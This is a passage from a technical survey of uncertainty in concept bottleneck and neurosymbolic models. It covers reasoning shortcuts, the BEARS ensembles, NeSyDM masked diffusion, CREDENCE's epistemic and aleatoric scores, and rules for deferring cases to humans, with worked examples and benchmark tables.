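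Suppose the hidden legs have a 0.5 probability of being black, the wings have a 0.95 probability of being black, and the two concepts have a co-occurrence strength of 0.8. If the source gate for the wings is 0.9, the evidence for black legs is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684 and the evidence against is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036. The suggested probability is therefore 0.684 / 0.72 = 0.95. It is weighted by a factor that depends on the total evidence, 0.72 / (0.72 + 1) = 0.42. With the other factors at 1, the leg probability rises to 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.45 = 0.69. If the wings are also in doubt and their gate is 0.1, it rises only to 0.53.

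The separate matrices solve part of the problem with exclusion, since a strong entry can push down all nine other colours at once. The relation called implication is really a one-way co-occurrence, because the formula counts the presence of spots as evidence for a pattern and their absence as evidence against it.

Sui and colleagues tested how well the models recover when growing shares of their concept predictions are reversed. Averaged over all shares and three datasets, concept accuracy was 76.0% for ReCBM, 56.4% for SCBM and about 50% for models that ignore dependencies. Label accuracy was 57.6% for ReCBM and 36.1% for SCBM. However, the test favors ReCBM because every reversed concept is given the maximum uncertainty, so the source gate can block it, and ReCBM's training included reversed concepts marked in the same way. Confident mistakes by the concept predictor would not be marked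 as uncertain.

The most informative result for deferral comes from removing the gates. On images of white blood cells with half the concepts reversed, this cut label accuracy from 76.0% to 14.7%, about the same as without any relations (13.9%). Concept accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 74.8%. Relations between concepts can therefore spread errors as well as correct them, and a small drop in concept accuracy can cause a large drop in label accuracy.

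Unlike the other models, ReCBM lets a user mark a concept as unreliable without supplying a value for it. If a birder says that she can't see the legs, the system can set the uncertainty of the leg concepts to the maximum and infer their values from reliable concepts. In tests where half the predictions were wrong, marking more of them as unreliable improved both concept and label accuracy, though no one supplied the right values.

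### One question can settle several concepts

When concepts are correlated, asking about a less uncertain concept can be more useful than asking about the most uncertain one. Suppose one concept has a probability of 0.5 and no correlation with any other, while another has a probability of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.8 with four others. Asking about the second removes 64% of the logit variance of each of the four. This reduction does not depend on the answer, so a system can calculate it before asking. The tests of SCBM chose concepts only by how close their probabilities were to 0.5, which ignores correlations, so SCBM's advantage might grow with a better rule. The rule should also account for whether the concepts affect the label.

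For 166 of the 200 species in CUB, Sui and colleagues found a small set of concepts (8.4 on average) that was enough for ReCBM to distinguish the species from all others with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, which weights the species and the rest equally. Once a system has a likely species, it could ask only about that species' set. The shared labels help here too, because the answers came from the species' labels rather than from what a person saw.

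A wrong answer also spreads to correlated concepts. If someone mistakenly confirms black wings in the two-logit example, the probability of black legs rises to 0.87 and their variance falls, so the system is less likely to ask about the legs and discover the mistake. Even without such spreading, *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that slight errors in the corrections caused a pronounced loss of accuracy. How often people make such errors, and on which concepts, therefore matters more for a joint model.

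*Measuring What Matters* tested a different joint model, the energy-based CBM, on images of invented robots. Its label accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0% when a perfect source corrected at most one concept per image, and to 81.4% when a simulated expert with 80% accuracy corrected up to three. A standard CBM improved in both cases, from 84.5% to 91.8% and 86.6% respectively. A joint distribution therefore does not guarantee that corrections help. Spreading corrections to correlated concepts may not be the cause of the drop, though, because the energy-based model predicts the label directly from the image until someone intervenes.

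A correct answer can also mislead if the correlation does not hold for the case at hand. Some crows have white patches on their wings. If a birder reports them, a model trained on species-level labels may raise the probability of a white belly and other magpie features, and become more certain. Learned correlations are least reliable in the unusual cases that a system should pass to an expert.

One remedy is to treat the answer as a noisy measurement of the logit, which adds a noise variance to the answered concept's variance in the update formulas. In the example with the logit set to 2, a noise variance of 1 halves the shift of the second logit from 1.6 to 0.8 and leaves its variance at 0.68 instead of 0.36. The noise could be larger for people who are less sure or for concepts they often get wrong. Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave uncertain human answers to future work. Whatever the rule,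 the thresholds for accepting a concept should come from held-out images for which people have already answered some questions, because the update changes the calibration.

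## Masked diffusion over concepts

Suppose a model is trained on pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, with a label that is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The digits are the concepts, but they are unlabelled, so the model has to learn them from the pair's label alone. If the label is 1, (0,1) and (1,0) fit it equally well, so ideally the model would give each a probability of 0.5.

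A model that assumes concepts are conditionally independent can't do this. To be unsure about both digits, it has to give each one a 0.5 probability of being a 1. Each of the four pairs, including (0,0) and (1,1), then has probability 0.25, so the label is right only half the time. The Gaussian models above avoid the problem by learning dependencies from concept labels, which are missing here.

Training then drives the independent model to a confident guess. Suppose it gives the first image a probability a of showing a 1, and the second a probability b. If the digits differ, the probability of the right label is

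a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

which rises with a when b is below 0.5 and falls with a when b is above 0.5. At a = b = 0.5 nothing moves. But if b drifts up to 0.51, training lowers a, and the lower a then pushes b up further. The model ends up almost certain of (0,1) or of (1,0), and chance decides which.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained 20 such models in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. All 20 learned to predict the label, but 11 classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The average concept ECE was 55%, because those 11 always gave the wrong digit a probability close to 1.

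### Reasoning shortcuts

Swapping the digits is an example of a reasoning shortcut, a wrong mapping from inputs to concepts that still yields correct labels. Let β be the rule that turns a concept vector c into a label. A mapping α from true concept vectors to predicted ones is a shortcut if it gets at least one vector wrong and

β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every c that occurs in the data. High label accuracy therefore cannot rule a shortcut out.

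*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from driving. A car has to stop for pedestrians and for red lights, so a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the same concepts with a rule that lets a vehicle ignore red lights in an emergency.

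Whether shortcuts arise depends on the label rule, the training data, the loss and the architecture. Concept labels are the most reliable remedy but are expensive. Background knowledge can also help. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) keep the independent concept predictor and add soft rules to the training loss, for example that a traffic light is rarely red and green at once. They found that such rules help only if they resolve an ambiguity that the labels leave open. In the two-digit example, a rule would have to treat 0 and 1 differently to help.

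CBMs that learn their label predictor from data can have shortcuts too, as *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) notes. Such a model could read only the first digit the wrong way round and learn that the label is 1 when the digits match, and the two mistakes would cancel out.

### Is independence the problem?

An independent model that is uncertain about several concepts gives some probability to every combination of their values. It can therefore represent this uncertainty without making the label uncertain only if all those combinations lead to the same label. For example, if the label equals the first digit, uncertainty about the second digit does not affect it. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary in general, and point out that rules of this kind have little practical use.

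Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) disagree in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, arguing that models settle on a single solution because people apply the methods improperly, not because of independence. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the test problem behind this argument has no shortcuts, because its label is 0 only if both digits are 1, so every pair with that label shows the model what a 1 looks like. They compared several models on this problem and on the original one. The joint model has one output for each of the four pairs, and the autoregressive model predicts the second digit given the first. The "label" loss rewards only correct labels, while the "uniform" loss rewards spreading probability evenly over all pairs that fit the label.

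| Model and loss | Concept accuracy, with shortcut | Concept ECE, with shortcut | Concept accuracy, no shortcut | Concept ECE, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, label | 45.0% | 55.0% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Autoregressive, label | 45.0% | 55.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Autoregressive, uniform | 51.0% | 10.2% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Joint, uniform | 45.6% | 6.6% | 75.7% | 0.8% |

All four predicted the label with at least 99.7% accuracy on both problems. With the label loss, the autoregressive model fails in the same way as the independent one, although it could represent the right uncertainty. Faronius and Dos Martires are therefore partly right, since removing the independence assumption is not enough. But removing it is necessary, because the independent model did not even learn the label with the uniform loss. On the problem without a shortcut, the uniform loss lowered the autoregressive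 model's concept accuracy by 11 percentage points, because it rewards uncertainty even about digits that the data determine.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) adds that independence is a modelling choice that many neurosymbolic systems do not make. For instance, programs in DeepProbLog, a logic programming language with neural networks as inputs, can express dependent concepts through shared causes. The benchmark programs below don't use this option, so DeepProbLog serves there as a baseline that assumes independence.

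### BEARS: an ensemble of different shortcuts

According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), the model should give equal probability to concept vectors that the data cannot distinguish. For the two digits, this means 0.5 for (0,1) and 0.5 for (1,0), even if both digits are legible. One labelled digit in the training set would change these probabilities, but a sharper scan would not.

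BEARS, the method of Marconato and colleagues, gets there with an ensemble of independent models. It trains the members one after another, and member t maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ × KL(p_t ‖ average of members 1 to t) + γ₂ × H(p_t)

where p_t is the member's distribution over concept vectors, H is its entropy, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The KL divergence rewards a member for predicting different concepts from the earlier ones.

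Suppose the first member has learned to swap the digits. A second member that also swaps them has a KL divergence of 0, while one that reads them correctly has a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and an equally good label likelihood. The second member is therefore likely to learn the correct reading. Their average assigns probability 0.5 to each valid pair and 0 to (0,0) and (1,1). The average is not an independent model, although both members are.

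One of the tests was MNIST Half, a task from RSBench, a set of benchmarks with known shortcuts. The model sees two digits between 0 and 4 and their sum, but training includes only the pairs 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4, in either order. The first two sums fix how the model must read zeros and ones. For the other digits there are three solutions:

| Image shows | Correct reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
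|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In every column, the first two readings add up to 5, and the first and third add up to 6. DeepProbLog had a concept ECE of 69% on this task, and BEARS reduced it to 37%. An ordinary ensemble, whose members, unlike those of BEARS, do not have to disagree about concepts, reduced it only to 64%. A version built on Kim and colleagues' ProbCBM also reached 64%, so learned variances do not replace training models to disagree. Plain DeepProbLog had a label ECE of 2%, so well-calibrated labels are not evidence that a model has avoided a shortcut.

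Five to ten members were enough in these experiments. Training time grows in proportion to their number.

### Masking and unmasking concepts

In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) replace the ensemble with a single model, NeSyDM. It uses masked diffusion, in which a network learns to fill in blanks. This technique is also used to generate text.

The masking process takes a complete concept vector and a time t between 0 and 1, and hides each concept with probability t, so every concept is visible at t = 0 and hidden at t = 1. The unmasking model is a neural network that reverses this process. It takes the image and the partly masked vector, returns a probability distribution for each hidden concept, and leaves the visible values unchanged.

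To make a prediction, the system starts from nothing but masks:

1. Pick a masked concept at random.
2. Draw its value from the unmasking model's distribution, given the image and all values filled in so far.
3. Repeat until every concept has a value.
4. Apply the fixed program that turns concepts into a label.

For an image of a 0 next to an image of a 1, one run might look like this, with question marks for masks:

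| Step | Before | Probability of a 1 | Draw | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (?, ?) | 0.5 for each digit | First digit is 0 | (0, ?) |
| 2 | (0, ?) | 1 for the second digit | Second digit is 1 | (0, 1) |

If the draw in step 1 gives a 1 instead, step 2 predicts a 0 and the run ends at (1,0). Over many runs, each pair comes up about half the time, and the program always returns "different". The network predicts the masked concepts independently within each step, so the dependence between them comes from step 2 conditioning on the result of step 1.

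For this to work, the network has to see both images at every step. The network van Krieken and colleagues built for their digit tasks predicts each digit from only its own image and the values filled in so far. Such a network could not determine whether the two images match if it were given a 1 and had already predicted a 0 for the other image. It can handle MNIST Half because a 3 or a 4 always appears next to a 2 in training.

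Filling in hundreds of concepts one by one is slow, so the system can also fill in several per step. Concepts filled in during the same step are again sampled independently of each other. If the system fills in each of the two digits at a random one of T equal time steps, both land in the same step with probability 1/T, and half of those runs give an impossible pair. With 20 steps, 2.5% of the samples would be impossible pairs.

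### Training without concept labels

The unmasking model needs complete concept vectors to practise on, but the training data contain only images and labels. The model therefore generates its own. It runs the sampler above with one change: at each step it draws several candidate vectors and strongly prefers the one whose program output best matches the known label. Call the result c. The training procedure then picks a random t, masks c accordingly, and computes a loss with three terms. With the schedule used here, they are:

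- **Concept unmasking loss:** −(1/t) × the sum of log p(c_i | image, partly masked vector) over the masked concepts. It rewards the network for restoring c.
- **Output unmasking loss:** −log of the probability that the program returns the right label when the network fills in all remaining masks at once. If the label has several parts, such as the cells of a path, the loss adds up one such term for each part.
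- **Entropy term:** −H, where H is the entropy of the distribution from which c comes. It rewards the model for covering all concept vectors that fit the label.

In the two-digit example, the loss depends heavily on the third term. All three terms are zero for a model that always guesses (1,0). For a model that gives (0,1) and (1,0) half the probability each, the first term averages ln 2 = 0.69 and the third is −0.69, so they cancel. The second term is 0.69 whenever both digits are masked, because filling in both at once gives the wrong label half the time. If t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both digits are masked a third of the time, so with equal weights the total averages 0.23 and the loss would favour the model that always guesses (1,0).

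Van Krieken and colleagues do not give this calculation, but their settings are consistent with it. For the digit tasks, they gave the entropy term a large weight and the concept unmasking loss a very small one. With those weights, the total for the uncertain model in the example is about 0.23 − 0.8 × 0.69 = −0.32, which is lower than the total for the confident guess. They describe the weights as critical to performance. Too much entropy slows down training, and too little can leave the model badly calibrated. NeSyDM's concept uncertainty therefore depends partly on the chosen entropy weight, which they tuned on validation data to balance calibration against accuracy. Checking concept calibration requires at least some concept labels.

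Two approximations replace the exact entropy, which is too hard to compute. Both use the network's prediction when everything is masked. The *conditional* version is the entropy over only the concept vectors that fit the label, while the *unconditional* version is the entropy over all vectors. For two zeros in MNIST Half, only (0,0) gives the sum 0, so the conditional entropy is always zero and can't encourage uncertainty. The unconditional version rewards uncertainty even there. The conditional version also requires enumerating the valid vectors or representing them compactly, which is easy for two digits but infeasible for large problems.

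The output unmasking loss has a similar difficulty, since its exact value requires a sum over all concept vectors. NeSyDM estimates its gradient from S samples instead. If a share μ of the samples gives the right label, each sample j contributes the gradient of log p(c_j), multiplied by

(r_j − μ) / (μ(S − 1))

where r_j is 1 if sample j gives the right label and 0 otherwise. With four samples of which one is right, the right one gets a weight of 1 and the others −1/3 each. Training makes the first more probable and the others less so. If all four are wrong, there is no signal at all. Labels with many parts make this less likely, because a sample can get some parts right and others wrong.

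At prediction time, the system draws many concept vectors, applies the program to each, and returns the most frequent label. This is majority voting.

### How this differs from an ordinary CBM

Unlike the CBMs in the earlier sections, NeSyDM learns without concept labels and uses a fixed program instead of a learned label predictor, so it needs the guessed vectors, the entropy term and the gradient estimator.

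With concept labels, most of this machinery would be unnecessary. One could mask the true concepts, train the network to restore them with the first loss term alone, and fit a label predictor separately. Nobody seems to have published a test of this supervised version. It would resemble the autoregressive CBM of Havasi and colleagues, but without a fixed order of concepts. When a person confirms a concept, the system could start with that value filled in and everything else masked, without reweighting samples. On CUB, however, the shared labels would still make the model overconfident about hidden parts.

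NeSyDM allows the same kind of intervention. If someone reports that the first digit is a 0, the sampler starts at (0, ?) and fills in the second digit given the first. This helps only with the current pair of images, and the next pair is just as uncertain unless someone adds the answer to the training data and retrains the network.

### Path planning

The largest test of NeSyDM was a path-planning task. The input is a picture of a map, the concepts are the weights for crossing each cell of a grid, and the program is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the path with the lowest total weight from one corner to the opposite one. Each cell has one of five possible weights, so a 30 by 30 grid has 5⁹⁰⁰ possible concept vectors.

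| Method | 12 × 12 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|
| I-MLE | 97.2% | 93.7% |
| EXAL | 94.2% | 80.9% |
| A-NeSI | 94.6% | 17.1% |
| A-NeSI with reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 67.6% |
| NeSyDM | 99.4% | 97.4% |

A path counts as correct if its total cost is the lowest possible. I-MLE predicts each cost as a continuous number, while the other methods choose among the five values. On the large grid, NeSyDM beat every other method by a clear margin. Its results also varied far less between runs than those of A-NeSI with reinforcement learning, which had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

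This is good evidence that the training method works at scale, but it is little evidence about uncertainty, because the table only measures whether the path was right. Van Krieken and colleagues also tested the addition of two 15-digit numbers, where NeSyDM's accuracy was 77.3%, about the same as that of the best approximate method. The digits in this task do not depend on each other, so the network did not use the values already filled in, and the test did not use the main advantage of diffusion.

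### Results on tasks with shortcuts

The RSBench tasks are more relevant to concept uncertainty. MNIST Even-Odd is like MNIST Half but uses all ten digits, and shortcuts affect all of them. In BDD-OIA, the model predicts 21 concepts, such as red lights and pedestrians, from features of a dashcam image, then derives which of four driving actions are safe. For the digit tasks, NeSyDM uses the conditional entropy, and the scores are accuracies. For BDD-OIA, the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over labels or concepts.

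| Task | Method | Label score | Concept score | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 69.4% |
| | BEARS | 99.2% | 43.3% | 36.8% |
| | NeSyDM | 99.1% | 71.2% | 4.6% |
| MNIST Even-Odd | DeepProbLog | 70.8% | 0.4% | 81.0% |
| | BEARS | 92.0% | 0.5% | 28.8% |
| | NeSyDM | 98.3% | 20.3% | 2.6% |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 63.7% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| | BEARS | 60.8% | 19.3% | 16.0% |
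| | NeSyDM | 61.7% | 18.5% | 18.9% |

The BDD-OIA figures for DeepProbLog and BEARS differ from those Marconato and colleagues published, because van Krieken and colleagues found errors in the code for the metrics and recomputed the figures.

On MNIST Half, DeepProbLog seems to have learned one of the two shortcuts in the table above each time. The training set contains seven different pairs, counting both orders, and three of them consist only of zeros and ones. If the seven are equally common, a model that classifies every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly has a concept accuracy of 3/7, or 42.9%, which is very close to DeepProbLog's 42.8%. A model chosen at random from the three solutions would average 62%. NeSyDM's 71% is higher, though it is not clear why.

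On Even-Odd, NeSyDM's concept ECE is 2.6%, far below DeepProbLog's 81%, but its concept accuracy is only about 20%. Both figures are possible because the model is rarely confident. It gives its chosen digits a probability of around 0.2 on average, and about a fifth of them are right. A person who reads these probabilities will not be misled but will learn little about the digits. A system that accepted only digits with a probability above 0.9 would pass nearly all of them to a human. The low ECE also does not guarantee that wrong digits tend to get lower probabilities than correct ones.

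DeepProbLog's 0.4% is far below the 10% that random guessing among ten digits would give. It had learned an interpretation in which almost every digit was wrong.

Concept calibration depended heavily on the form of the entropy term. With the unconditional version, NeSyDM's concept ECE was 37.9% on MNIST Half, no better than BEARS, and 20.9% on Even-Odd. Van Krieken and colleagues tuned the weights only for the conditional version, which may exaggerate the difference. The conditional version gave the best calibration, but it does not scale to the largest problems.

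Neither BEARS nor NeSyDM is clearly better across tasks. On BDD-OIA, the only one of the three tasks with real driving scenes, BEARS was slightly better calibrated and slightly better at predicting concepts, while NeSyDM was slightly better at predicting actions. The 2025 survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* therefore overstates NeSyDM's calibration when it reports that NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS. The survey also notes that NeSyDM does not require choosing an ensemble size. In *Moose*, Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026) added both methods to a system that learns concepts from a formal description of how categories relate, and found that NeSyDM was better calibrated and BEARS more accurate.

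New combinations of familiar digits remain difficult. On pairs that MNIST Half leaves out of training, such as 3+4, NeSyDM got 28% of the sums and 62% of the digits right, with a concept ECE of 11%. DeepProbLog got 6% of the sums right, with a concept ECE of 87%. NeSyDM got almost no sums right on new pairs in Even-Odd.

### Which score should trigger deferral

In the two-digit example, all samples agree on the label, so a rule that defers when the votes are divided never defers, even though the model has no idea which digit is which. Entropy over the concepts would detect this. There are two ways to measure it: *marginal* entropy considers one concept at a time, and *joint* entropy considers complete concept vectors. Here are both, in bits, alongside the share of votes for the most frequent label:

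| Situation | Sampled pairs | Marginal entropies | Joint entropy | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training never settled which digit is which | (0,1) and (1,0) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Second digit illegible | (0,0) and (0,1) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Both digits illegible | All four | 1 and 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Confident shortcut | Only (1,0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 100% |

The vote share is a suitable trigger for deferring if only the label matters and new cases resemble the training data. In the first situation the label is correct, and asking a human about the digits would waste their time. But the vote share is unsuitable if a person will read the concepts or another program will use them. For example, if a second program reports whether the first digit is larger than the second, its votes on the same samples split evenly, and the system would defer. The votes should therefore come from every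 program that will use the concepts, including any added later.

Marginal entropy identifies which concept to ask about, but its sum over concepts can overstate how many questions are needed. The sum is 2 bits in both the first and third situations, although one answer removes all the uncertainty in the first and only half of it in the third. Joint entropy distinguishes the two situations. In the first, the sum of the marginal entropies exceeds the joint entropy by 1 bit, which is exactly how much information an answer about one digit gives about the other.

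A reasonable procedure is to ask about the concept with the highest marginal entropy, fill in the answer, and sample again. If the joint entropy or the division of votes is still too high after a few questions, the system can defer the whole case. No threshold helps in the last row of the table, where the model is wrong but has low uncertainty. Independent models with a shortcut are typically in this state, which is the reason to use BEARS or NeSyDM.

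Marconato and colleagues tested using concept uncertainty to choose which examples people should label for further training. The task used patterns of coloured shapes, and the model started with concept labels for ten red squares. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests for labels. With DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, it levelled off at around 75%, no better than with random requests. This supports using concept entropy to choose what to ask people. However, their answers in this test improved the model for later cases, whereas deferral has to settle the current one.

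The concepts shown to a human should come from the complete vector sampled most often. If the system picks the most frequent value of each digit separately, it may display (0,0) in the two-digit example, a pair it never sampled. Computing the sum from separately chosen digits reduced label accuracy from 99% to 60% on MNIST Half and from 99% to 25% on Even-Odd. For new pairs of digits, choosing each digit separately raised accuracy somewhat, because the dependencies learned in training no longer held.

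### The cost of repeated sampling

Van Krieken and colleagues drew 8 samples per input for path planning and 1,000 for RSBench. Eight samples can be enough to find the majority label, but they are too few to compare a concept's estimated probability reliably with a threshold. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.18 with 8 samples and 0.016 with 1,000.

If the model fills in concepts one at a time, drawing 1,000 samples takes 21,000 evaluations of the unmasking network for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, and would take 112,000 for the 112 concepts of CUB. The samples can run in parallel, and the system needs to process the image only once if just a small network at the end receives the partly masked concepts, as in the BDD-OIA model. BEARS needs only one pass through each of its five to ten members and gets each member's concept probabilities without sampling,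 but it takes longer to train.

Joint entropy is the hardest of the three scores to estimate. An estimate based on counting how often each vector occurs among 1,000 samples cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even if the true value is 50. A better estimate uses the probabilities with which the model drew each value. In the two-step run above, these were 0.5 and 1, so the estimate is −log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 1 = 1 bit, which is the correct joint entropy. With more concepts, the estimate is the average of this sum over many runs. It can be somewhat too low if the network's predictions depend on the order in which it fills in the concepts.

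## Separating missing knowledge from ambiguous input

A concept's entropy can be high because a digit is illegible or because training did not determine which digit is which, and entropy alone does not distinguish the two. CREDENCE, a CBM for text that Mukherjee and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, gives each concept an epistemic score for missing knowledge and an aleatoric score for ambiguous input. In their example, the review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose," a model might give "good service" a probability of 0.6 because it has seen few hedges like "I suppose" or because people would disagree about what the reviewer meant.

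### An interval from five heads

A credal set is a set of probability distributions. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is simply a range of probabilities, such as 0.6 to 0.8. CREDENCE builds this range and its two scores as follows:

1. A pre-trained language model, which stays frozen, turns the text into a vector.
2. Five small networks called heads each predict every concept from that vector. They differ in size and in dropout rate, so that they do not all learn the same function.
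3. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities are the ends of the concept's interval.
4. The variance of the five probabilities is the epistemic score.
5. A separate ambiguity head returns the aleatoric score. It learns from annotations that show whether people found the concept unclear.
6. A linear label predictor receives the average of the five probabilities.

With four heads instead of five, to keep the numbers even, three concepts might look like this:

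| Head probabilities | Average | Interval | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.08 |

As with the ensembles in the first section, the first row suggests an ambiguous input and the second suggests a model that lacks data. CREDENCE needs the ambiguity head because the variance alone cannot detect the ambiguity in the first row. The variance would also be 0 if every head returned 0.99.

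The interval depends only on the two most extreme heads, so it is the same in the last two rows. It also tends to be wider with more heads. On restaurant reviews, the average width grew from 0.078 with three heads to 0.195 with twenty. An interval of 0.6 to 0.8 therefore has no stated chance of containing the true probability.

Intervals for concepts also give a range for the label. Suppose the logit for "positive review" is 3 × (good food) − 2 × (noisy) − 1, with good food between 0.6 and 0.8 and noisy between 0.1 and 0.9. The lowest logit combines the lowest value for good food with the highest for noisy, which gives 1.8 − 1.8 − 1 = −1. The highest logit does the opposite and gives 2.4 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.2. The probability of a positive review then lies between 0.27 and 0.77, and a cautious system would defer. This range can be too wide, because perhaps no single head predicts both the lowest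 value for good food and the highest for noisy. In their experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues classify with the average and sort inputs by the variance, so their results provide little evidence about the intervals.

### How well the two scores track error and ambiguity

Mukherjee and colleagues tested CREDENCE on the four text datasets from their comparison with ProbCBM. The main dataset, CEBaB, contains restaurant reviews labelled with the concepts food, service, ambiance and noise. They used eight baselines, made up of four general methods, including MC dropout and ordinary ensembles, and four kinds of CBM. The table compares CREDENCE with the strongest CBM baseline, an ensemble of five complete models. All figures are Spearman correlations, and the limit is the correlation that a perfect ordering of errors would reach at CREDENCE's accuracy, calculated as before.

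| Dataset | Epistemic score and error: ensemble | CREDENCE | Limit | Aleatoric score and ambiguity: ensemble | CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.189 | 0.287 | 0.78 | 0.356 | 0.785 |
| GoEmotions | 0.052 | 0.071 | 0.87 | 0.118 | 0.198 |
| HateXplain | 0.184 | 0.267 | 0.75 | 0.271 | 0.445 |
| SST-2 | 0.274 | 0.342 | 0.51 | no labels | no labels |

The epistemic score tracks error better than the ensemble on every dataset. It is also much faster, since five heads on a shared encoder take 1.4 times as long as a standard CBM, while five full models take five times as long. But its correlation with error is modest, and on GoEmotions it is close to zero. The correlation also depends on how the heads differ. On CEBaB, it fell from 0.287 to 0.087 when all five heads had the same size and dropout rate.

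The aleatoric results look stronger, but unlike the baselines, the ambiguity head trains on the same kind of annotation that the test uses. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed this head and used the disagreement between heads instead, the correlation on CEBaB dropped from 0.785 to 0.356, the same as the ensemble's. A version that learned ambiguity without annotator labels reached 0.523. The gain therefore comes mostly from the human labels, and other CBMs could add a head trained on such labels.

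On CEBaB, these labels also measure something other than disagreement. They record how many annotators chose "unknown" for a concept, which was the answer in 52% of cases. If five people all mark the noise level as unknown because the review never mentions it, they agree completely. *CEBaB* (2022), which introduced the dataset, reports high consensus among its annotators. Reviews with high aleatoric scores have 4.2 words on average, against 12.1 for the rest, so the score seems mainly to detect what a review leaves out, like the crow's hidden legs. That is useful, but it is different from detecting words that people interpret differently.

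### Four combinations and four actions

Mukherjee and colleagues choose an action by averaging each score over the concepts and calling the average high if it is above the median. The accuracies are for labels on CEBaB.

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Action | Accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer automatically | 78.8% | Praise for both service and food |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% | Incredible lobster, terrible service |
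| Low | High | Send to a human for review | 85.7% | "Disappointing." |
| High | High | Abstain or escalate | 65.3% | "Been there many times." |

The four accuracies average 71.6%, which matches the model's overall accuracy in the previous table, so the groups are probably about equal in size. If so, answering only the first group gives a selective accuracy of 79% at an answer rate of 25%. Answering both groups with low epistemic scores gives 82% at an answer rate of 50%, which is better on both measures. The inputs with high epistemic scores have an accuracy of only 61%.

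The aleatoric score, by contrast, does not help find errors here. Accuracy is about 76% when the score is high and 68% when it is low. Sending the third group to a human therefore uses that person's time on the cases the model gets right most often. Mukherjee and colleagues defend this, arguing that people may legitimately dispute the label even when the model matches the majority. This makes sense in content moderation, for example, where a disputed decision is a problem in itself, but a system that defers to avoid errors should answer these cases itself.

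The second group is the best one to hand over to a human. Its text is clear, so a human can usually label it easily, while the model is wrong 43% of the time. Collecting training data may improve later predictions, but it doesn't label the current review. The human's label can also serve as a new training example.

The input "Disappointing." mentions none of the four concepts, yet the model correctly predicts a negative label. The concept scores must therefore carry some general sentiment, which would be leakage. Leakage is plausible because CREDENCE trains its concept heads and label predictor jointly.

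Median cut-offs also make "high" relative, because they label half of the inputs uncertain however small the scores are. The input "Been there many times." counts as high with a variance of 0.005, or a standard deviation of 7 percentage points between heads, far less than in the example with 0.1 and 0.9. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow, which a median cut-off would hide.

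### Which concepts to correct

Mukherjee and colleagues also replaced five concepts per input with their true values. Replacing the concepts with the highest aleatoric scores raised label accuracy by 19.1 percentage points on SST-2 and 18.7 on CEBaB, while replacing those with the highest epistemic scores raised it by 2.1 and 6.4. They conclude that people should correct ambiguous concepts first because these matter most for the label.

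The published numbers don't support this conclusion well. All versions of CREDENCE already classify at least 88.6% of SST-2 correctly, so a gain of 19.1 points would take accuracy above 100%. The experiment must have used a weaker model or only part of the data. CEBaB has only four concepts, so replacing five would replace all of them, and the order could not affect the result. Even if the gains are real, they come from inserting a stored label, and a person reading a review that never mentions noise cannot supply the noise level.

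### Mistakes that all heads share

In the group that CREDENCE would answer automatically, 21.2% of labels are wrong. One cause is negation, as when the model treats "not bad" as negative. The variance is low if all five heads make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely because the heads use the same frozen encoder and training labels, so a distinction that the encoder misses is unavailable to every head. BEARS rewards its members for disagreeing, whereas CREDENCE only varies the size and settings of its heads.

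The problem is common to most methods. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the values to be predicted from known random functions with known noise. They could then calculate the true uncertainty, and they split its epistemic part in two:

epistemic uncertainty = spread of the functions that fit the data + gap between the model's prediction and the best available one

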